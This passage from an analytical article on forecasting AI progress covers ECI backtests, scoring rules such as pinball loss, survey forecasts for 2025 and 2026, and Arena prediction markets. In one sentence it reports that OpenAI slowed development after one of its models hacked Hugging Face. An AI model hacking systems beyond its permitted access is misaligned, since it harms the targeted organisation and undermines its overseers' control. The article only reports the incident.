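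This range is more than three times as wide as the range from past changes, but it covers something different, the score of the next record-setting model if that model comes out on the given date. It doesn't include the possibility of a flat month. Its lower end is below Fable 5's existing score, although a new record within the same edition would have to be higher. The formula also leaves out the uncertainty from fitting a slope to only 13 models. The usual correction would widen the scatter around the line by about 17% at that date.

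### What a forecaster could have known

By the end of August, the public knew that OpenAI had a strong unreleased model. The statement of 7 August was about cybersecurity, though, and several of Epoch AI's cybersecurity benchmarks don't count towards the general ECI. So although the statement was good evidence that Astra was capable, it didn't help much in estimating how many ECI points Astra would gain.

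OpenAI's past release dates suggested that a launch was due. Its five main launches from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 came 56, 28, 49 and 77 days apart, and by 30 September, 83 days would have passed since GPT-5.6, longer than any of those gaps. But OpenAI had decided in August to slow its frontier development after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A reasonable forecaster could have put the chance of a September release anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

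The public did not have access to the exact date, the ECI score, the benchmark results that OpenAI published at launch, or the balance of Astra's strengths. According to Jaeho Lee, Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software-engineering version, 3 points behind Fable 5.1. A forecaster who had judged the coming model only by its coding could have expected no gain that month.

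Knowing the release date would have removed only part of the error. Had a new record been certain, adding the median of the 12 past jumps, 2.2 points, would have given a forecast of 164.7, still 2.3 points below 167.

The opposite risk is that an expected launch is cancelled, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but dropped the plan because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and the news came out on 28 September. A forecaster who expected the launch might have put the chance of an October record at 80%, which makes the median rise 2.0 points. The cancellation could have lowered that chance below 50% and the median rise to zero. A forecaster who learned of the plan only when its cancellation was reported had less reason to change a base-rate forecast, because it had never included the launch.

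### October and November

The next table continues the unadjusted forecast for two more months, adding each new change to the list of past changes. It uses 167 for September.

| Month (2026) | Latest value | Median forecast | 90% quantile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 162.5 | 162.8 | 165.2 | 167 |
| October | 167 | 167.4 | 170.0 | Probably 167 |
| November | 167 | 167.3 | 170.0 | About 174 |

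The ECI record probably did not rise in October. At the end of the month, Zvi listed Kimi K3.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra among the new releases, but neither was likely to set a record. The earlier Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5 on the ECI, and GPT-5.6 Terra was 2 points behind the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, but the public could not use it yet.

The November value is less certain because it comes second-hand, from Globaia's charts of Epoch AI data, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. Anthropic announced that model on 9 November, and Zvi reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on the ECI. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so a later November release probably did not change the value.

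A rise of 7 points in a month is larger than any in the previous two years. Over the three months from the end of August, the frontier rose by about 11.5 points, compared with 3.5 at the trend rate and 6.6 in the best earlier three-month period. Three changes drawn at random from the original 23 add up to that much only about 1% of the time.

Re-estimation is unlikely to explain all of the rise. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, and Sol's score moved from 11 points above it to 12, which suggests that the scale stretched by about 8%. That would account for roughly 2 of the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, and would still leave a three-month rise of more than 9 points. Faster progress seems the most likely explanation, although large releases can also fall close together by chance. Comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 within one edition would show how much of the rise was due to better models.

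The upper end of Epoch AI's trend interval for the date Fable 5.2 was announced is about 173.9, so a rounded score of 174 is right at its edge.

### Comparing errors with persistence

An average error of 3 points could be good or bad, depending on how much the frontier moved. Dividing it by the error of the persistence forecast takes account of that:

$$\text{relative MAE} = \frac{\sum |y-\hat y|}{\sum |y-y_{\text{last}}|}$$

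The sums run over all the forecasts being judged. Here *y* is the outcome, *ŷ* is the forecast, and *y*<sub>last</sub> is the latest value at the time of the forecast. A result below 1 means the rule beat persistence.

For September to November, persistence missed by 4.5, 0 and 7 points. The drift rule, which adds 1.17 points each month, missed by 3.3, 1.2 and 5.8 points, so its relative MAE is 0.90. In the earlier two-year backtest, it was 1.12 at one month and 0.41 at three months.

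The forecaster has to add up the errors before dividing. A separate ratio for October would require dividing by zero, and a month when the frontier rose 0.3 points would produce a huge ratio for any rule that forecast a typical rise.

### Scoring a range with pinball loss

Relative MAE ignores the width of the range. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, gives each stated quantile its own penalty. For a quantile *q* with probability τ and an outcome *y*, it is

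$$L_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

The 90% quantile for September was 165.2 and the outcome was 167, so the loss was 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. If the frontier had stayed at 162.5, the loss would have been 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27. Each point above a 90% quantile adds nine times as much loss as each point below it, because outcomes should rarely be above it.

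A wider range can score worse. Raising the upper limit to 168.2 would have reduced the September loss from 1.62 to 0.12 but increased the loss in a flat month from 0.27 to 0.57. If every month were like one of these two, the higher limit would reduce the average loss only if more than one month in six were like September.

The same trade-off explains why forecasters minimize their expected pinball loss by reporting the quantiles they believe. Raising *q* slightly adds 1 − τ per point to the loss if the outcome is below *q* and subtracts τ per point if it is above. The expected increase and decrease balance when the chance of an outcome above *q* is 1 − τ, which is 10% for a 90% quantile.

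A forecaster can score the whole forecast by averaging the losses for several quantiles. In September, the first row of the forecast table gets 0.45 for its 10% quantile, 2.10 for its median and 1.62 for its 90% quantile, an average of 1.39. A persistence forecast with all three quantiles at 162.5 gets 2.25. In a flat month, persistence gets zero and the range gets 0.14. The range therefore has a slightly higher loss than persistence in flat months, but a much lower one when there is a large jump.

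### How many forecasts it takes to judge a range

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. An 80% range should miss about one month in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that their 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes. The chance of a miss is 40% if the ranges are too narrow and 20% if they are not, so one miss raises the probability that they are too narrow from 25% to 40%. Three hits in the following months would lower it to about 22%.

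Misses on the same side are more informative. If the 90% quantiles had been right and the months independent, there would have been a 2.8% chance that at least two of the three outcomes from September to November landed above them. That is a good reason to widen the upper side of the next range, but it doesn't prove the quantiles were too low, partly because one of the two values is second-hand, and partly because someone who checks every three-month stretch will eventually find a bad one.

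The next table shows how many monthly forecasts it takes to have about an 80% chance of detecting that 80% ranges are too narrow, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the ranges are correct. The calculation treats the months as independent.

| True coverage of the "80%" ranges | Forecasts needed | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 1.4 years |
| 60% | 35 | 2.9 years |
| 70% | About 110 | About 9 years |

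With 35 forecasts, the forecaster would expect 7 misses and treat 12 as a sign of a problem. By the time all 35 have been scored, the index and the pace of progress may both have changed. Forecasting ten measures a month produces results sooner, but it provides less than ten times as much evidence because one strong model can break the record on all of them.

Coverage alone is also easy to manipulate. Someone could give an absurdly wide range in four months out of five and an absurdly narrow one in the fifth, and their 80% ranges would still contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Pinball loss would penalise both the wide ranges and the narrow ones.

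### Faults of backtests

Waiting three years for results is impractical, so most forecasters rely on backtests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways that these tests let in information from the future. The paper is about AI systems that answer forecasting questions, but several of the problems apply equally to forecasts made in a spreadsheet.

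The most obvious problem is revised data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. The worked forecast has the same problem, because it takes its past changes from the September edition instead of from editions saved at the time.

The choice of questions can leak the answer too. Someone testing forecasts in December 2026 might collect every threshold question that has already resolved. "Will the ECI frontier reach 170 by June 2027?" can be in that collection only if the answer is yes, because a "no" can't be confirmed until June. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least 3.8% of one published dataset and at least 10% of another. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test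 date.

Reconstructing what the public knew on a past date is hard. Search engines let users exclude newer pages, but Paleka and colleagues found pages with wrong dates and old pages with later additions. The ranking of old pages can also reflect what became important afterwards, which is why a search today for August news about OpenAI may put Astra at the top. Asking a language model to forget later events is also unreliable. GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was a month later, it described a meeting from November 2023.

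Even with clean data, a forecaster can go wrong by choosing the rule after seeing the results. If a forecaster tries ten useless adjustments and keeps any that passes a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, assuming independent tests. Less deliberate choices, such as the starting date, have the same effect. The 23 changes begin in September 2024 because analysts later recognised reasoning models as the start of a new trend. Starting in January 2025 instead would exclude the jump from o1 and make 3.2 points the largest rise in the data, so September's 4.5 would look unprecedented. The forecaster should choose the rule and the starting date on one part of the data and score them on a later part, or publish them before the outcome is known.

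Scoring can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks one outcome of an election and makes every related forecast fit it. This gives the forecaster a better chance of topping a ranking than honest probabilities would. In August 2026, someone could have assumed that Astra would launch in September and raised their forecasts for ten benchmarks accordingly. Good scores on all ten would then have come from one lucky guess about the launch date.

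Overlapping windows similarly exaggerate the evidence, as happened with the o1 jump in the three-month backtest. Collecting 35 three-month forecasts that don't overlap would take almost nine years.

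## How published forecasts have turned out

Most published forecasts of AI metrics are made 6 to 12 months ahead, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate forecasts for next month are. But they show how well people who follow AI closely can extend a trend, and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, asked its readers to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents made their forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 11 to 13 months ahead (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, which raised some of the scores that respondents started from. The table uses the results in Epoch AI's analysis of the survey and adds the error of a persistence forecast. Figures in brackets use the starting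 scores after o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of median | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 (0.52) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 (9.2) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
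| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7) |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. Persistence, which assumes scores stay the same, missed by 40 points using the original starting scores and by 30 using the scores after o3, so the median forecast's relative MAE is 0.25 or 0.33, respectively. Persistence is a weak baseline at this lead time because scores on all five benchmarks were rising fast.

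On SWE-bench Verified, the comparison with persistence (a forecast of no change) depends on the starting score. Starting from o3's 71.7%, the median forecast was only 2 points more accurate than persistence. AI Digest did not accept that score because it understood the score to be the best of five attempts at each problem. Under its rules, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024, and persistence from 62% would have missed by 19 points.

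The pooled median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between the medians of two groups that were both wrong. Respondents who answered before o3 was announced had a median about 30 points below the outcome, while those who answered afterward had a median about 10 points above it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 scored respondents in the earlier group and 275 in the later one, and a different mix would have changed the pooled median. Epoch AI thinks the later group read too much into a single jump. An Epoch AI analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, expecting the score to clearly exceed 50% by December.

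Some outcomes are uncertain too. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger, untested model might have scored higher.

### Why respondents missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

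A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low median forecast on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

An outdated starting score probably explains part of the error. The survey gave the record as 35%, but AI Digest later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% was a gain of 1.11 in log-odds over 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, reducing the error from 20 points to 11.

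Extending the trend would not have fixed the survey's remaining errors. The high forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made from fitted trends in February 2025 were 16 points too low for Cybench and 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. The several hundred people surveyed did similarly, with forecasts 20 points too low for Cybench and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified.

Respondents who expected very high SWE-bench scores pointed out that reasoning models are good at coding and that companies train hard for this benchmark. They also argued that scores in the seventies usually rise quickly towards the ceiling. Epoch AI considered these arguments sound and found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. It doubted that flawed problems were responsible, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%, and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the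 problems. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark, which makes flawed problems a more plausible explanation.

A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum, which averages about 1.8 across the benchmark's seven tasks.

### What the survey can show about its respondents

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about a third did. Across all five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. The figure was lowest for Cybench, at 70%, and highest for SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. Ranges for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were less reliable, and only 58% contained the outcome. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

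The 684 ranges are much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only five outcomes, and one strong model can raise all five scores. If the errors on *n* benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent benchmarks. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, chosen for illustration, that is 1.7. Nobody can estimate the real correlation from one year. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise together with the other three, though the survey's errors in 2025 did not all have the same sign.

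The respondents were also self-selected, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. One might expect people with these views to forecast faster progress, and on FrontierMath they did. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark results only slightly more accurately than those who expected them by then, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This comparison can't show how a sceptical group would have done, since hardly any sceptics took part.

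### Forecasters who graded themselves

The research group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That number depends on the averaging method. The group sorted its predictions by topic and then averaged the topics, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, which are higher because 7 of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends even more on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it originally published, which contained an error. Anyone who plans to score a forecast later should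 save the numbers behind the chart as well as the chart.

The scenario's clearest miss was a forecast only a few months ahead. It forecast that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. The forecast was off by 10.5 percentage points, while assuming no change would have been off by 2.5. The top score reached 80.9% by the end of the year, so the scenario was right that scores would keep rising but put the increase much too early. Timing errors matter less over a year than over a few months, when they can make a forecast worse than assuming no change.

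Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and concluded that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 was announced.

In early 2026, forecasts began to underestimate progress. Cotra published new forecasts in mid-January, and by early March she considered her forecast for METR's time horizon clearly too conservative. In August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she estimated that AI was reaching her qualitative milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several people she respects had told her in January that those predictions were probably too optimistic. AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that coding agents had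 improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

Correcting the 2026 forecasts for the optimism seen in the 2025 results would have made them worse. Cotra expected the ECI to rise by 15 points, from 154 to 169. Multiplying that rise by 0.65, the pace of progress relative to forecast in AI Futures Project's grading, would have given 164, but the record had reached about 174 by November. One year of errors on related measures is too little evidence to estimate a lasting bias.

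### Forecasts for the end of 2026

These forecasts resolve on 31 December, so the last column shows only how things stood at the latest available measurement.

| Forecast | Made in | Value at the time | Forecast for year's end | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, ECI | January | 154 | 169 | About 174 |
| Manifold traders, ECI | April | About 159 | About 174 | About 174 |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon | January | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | About a work week |
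| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 80% time horizon | April–May | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 h 06 min (8 May) |

Cotra's ECI forecast is almost exactly a drift forecast. She gave the recent growth rate as 15.5 points a year, which would take the record from 154 in mid-January to 169 at the end of December. If the record is still 174 then, her forecast will have been 5 points too low, while a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have been 20 points too low.

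On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides the possible scores into bands. On 19 April, traders gave a 28% chance to the band from 170 to 175 and 26% to the next one up. Interpolating within the bands puts the median at about 174. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from the April record would have given about 168, so the traders expected faster growth, and so far they have been right. But this is only one question, and as of November 2026 its result was largely due to one unusually strong model.

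The market's rules also affect how it compares with other ECI forecasts. It resolves to the scores that Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, including any revisions. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who resolves the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. A model released in December can count even if its score appears in January. AI Digest's 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, included the same question.

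Cotra's time-horizon forecast had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, although she doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long. A 40-hour work week is at the upper edge of this range, so her median was low but her range was reasonable. She also allowed for the new tasks that METR later introduced.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That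 already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of 216 days, close to the seven months in METR's original paper. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 129 days, as METR estimates for the 50% horizon, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to 5.9 hours by the end of the year. The starting value was also out of date, because METR had evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March. Respondents therefore seem to have used an old growth rate and started from an old record, both of which made their forecasts too low.

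The Forecasting Research Institute also reports an inaccurate forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Monthly markets on the top model

Real-money markets offer forecasts at much shorter lead times. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, let people bet every month on what will top Arena's text leaderboard. A winning contract pays $1.

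A Kalshi contract names one model, while a Polymarket contract names a company. The table combines Kalshi's contract terms (*TOPMODEL*) with Polymarket's June 2026 rules (*Which company has best AI model end of June?*).

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Time of check (New York) | 10 a.m. | Noon |
| Ordered by | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| First tie-break | Higher Arena score | Higher Arena score, unrounded |
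| Further tie-breaks | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of companies |

"UB" stands for upper bound. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with a margin of ±10, so their intervals overlapped and both could have been first. Arena now also publishes a plain rank by score, which has no ties.

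If Rank (UB) follows Arena's formula, the exchanges should almost never name different winners, although DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), from a site that tracks betting markets, warns that they could in a close race because they use different columns. In that case, the model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own, and it then wins Kalshi's tie-break on score. The exchanges should disagree only if the leaders' displayed scores are equal or the leaderboard changes between 10 a.m. and noon.

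Polymarket's rules have changed over time. In October 2025 it ranked companies by Arena score and broke ties alphabetically, as Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* shows. Under that rule, Google would have beaten xAI on a tied score even if xAI had the higher unrounded score. Anyone testing a forecast on old markets has to use the rules that applied to each market at the time.

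Both exchanges use the scores without style control, an adjustment for the way an answer looks. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, introduced it to separate the effects of length, headers, bold text and lists from the effect of content. On difficult prompts, the adjustment put Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with the leading OpenAI model and moved Llama 3.1 405B up to third. A forecaster can therefore predict the leader correctly for one version of the board but be wrong about the version the market uses. In June 2026, Polymarket ran a separate market, *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, with style control on. The setting probably also explains why DeFi Rate gave Carbon 1,539 points on 24 November, while Arena's usual text board gave it 1,527.

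On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval scores, which estimate a new model's score until it has enough human votes. Polymarket's December rules exclude models with these provisional scores, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), so a model released at the last minute needs enough human votes before it can win.

### What the prices reveal about releases

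Google won Polymarket's monthly market from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won it from February to September 2026, and Google won again in October. Picking the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months. Predicting the exact model is harder. From September 2025 to June 2026, the previous month's model won 7 of Kalshi's 10 markets, while the previous month's company won 9 of 10 on Polymarket. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so every contract lost.

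For most of a month, the leading company's price mostly reflects the chance that a rival will release a better model before the month ends. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and had ended Google's run at the top of the leaderboard by the next day. On 24 November, with six days left in the month, Google's price on Polymarket was 97%. If the chance of a new leading company is 2 in 14 for a whole month, it is about 3% for six days, so the price was close to what the base rate alone would suggest.

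A new model launch does not always change the leader. At the beginning of March, Anthropic's price was only 54%, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points behind and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, but Anthropic kept the lead. Traders can also overreact to a launch. In August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's price reached 73% before Google regained the lead and won.

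The available prices for later months are much less certain, as they should be:

| Date of price | Month of the contract | Favourite | Price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google | 74% | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google | 65% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | December 2026 | Anthropic | 48% | Not yet known |

The first two forecasts come from The Deep View's *Prediction markets* (2025). The third comes from PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026), which put Anthropic's chance of having the best model that same day at 97%. Google's two losses amount to one surprise, because Anthropic took the lead in February and kept it through June. They don't show that the December prices were wrong, since a 65% favourite should lose about a third of the time.

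### Accuracy at one month

There seems to be no public series of forecasts of a metric's value one month ahead that is comparable to the year-ahead surveys. The best evidence is still backtests, such as the one on the ECI, in which persistence and drift had similar errors at one month. The success of the survey medians over a year doesn't mean that the same people could beat persistence over a month, because most of the five benchmarks rose by several times the typical forecasting error in a year, while the frontier often doesn't move at all in a month.

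The Arena markets have one-month lead times, but they predict which company will lead, and nobody appears to have published measurements of their accuracy. Prices quoted in news reports are not a substitute, because reporters tend to pick dramatic ones. A proper test would record every company's price at a fixed time, such as noon on the first of each month.

The closest study is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le grouped contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, with no category for AI, and fitted a line relating each price *p* to the probability *P* that the contract paid out:

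$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Prices are accurate probabilities when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. For trades between a week and a month before the outcome, Le's slopes on Kalshi ranged from 1.09 for crypto to 1.83 for politics. If *a* = 0, a price of 70 cents would mean a probability of about 72% for crypto and 83% for politics.

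Without a slope for AI markets, a forecaster has no good basis for choosing between those figures. If favourites priced at 70% really won 83% of the time, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 70 independent monthly markets, or nearly six years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
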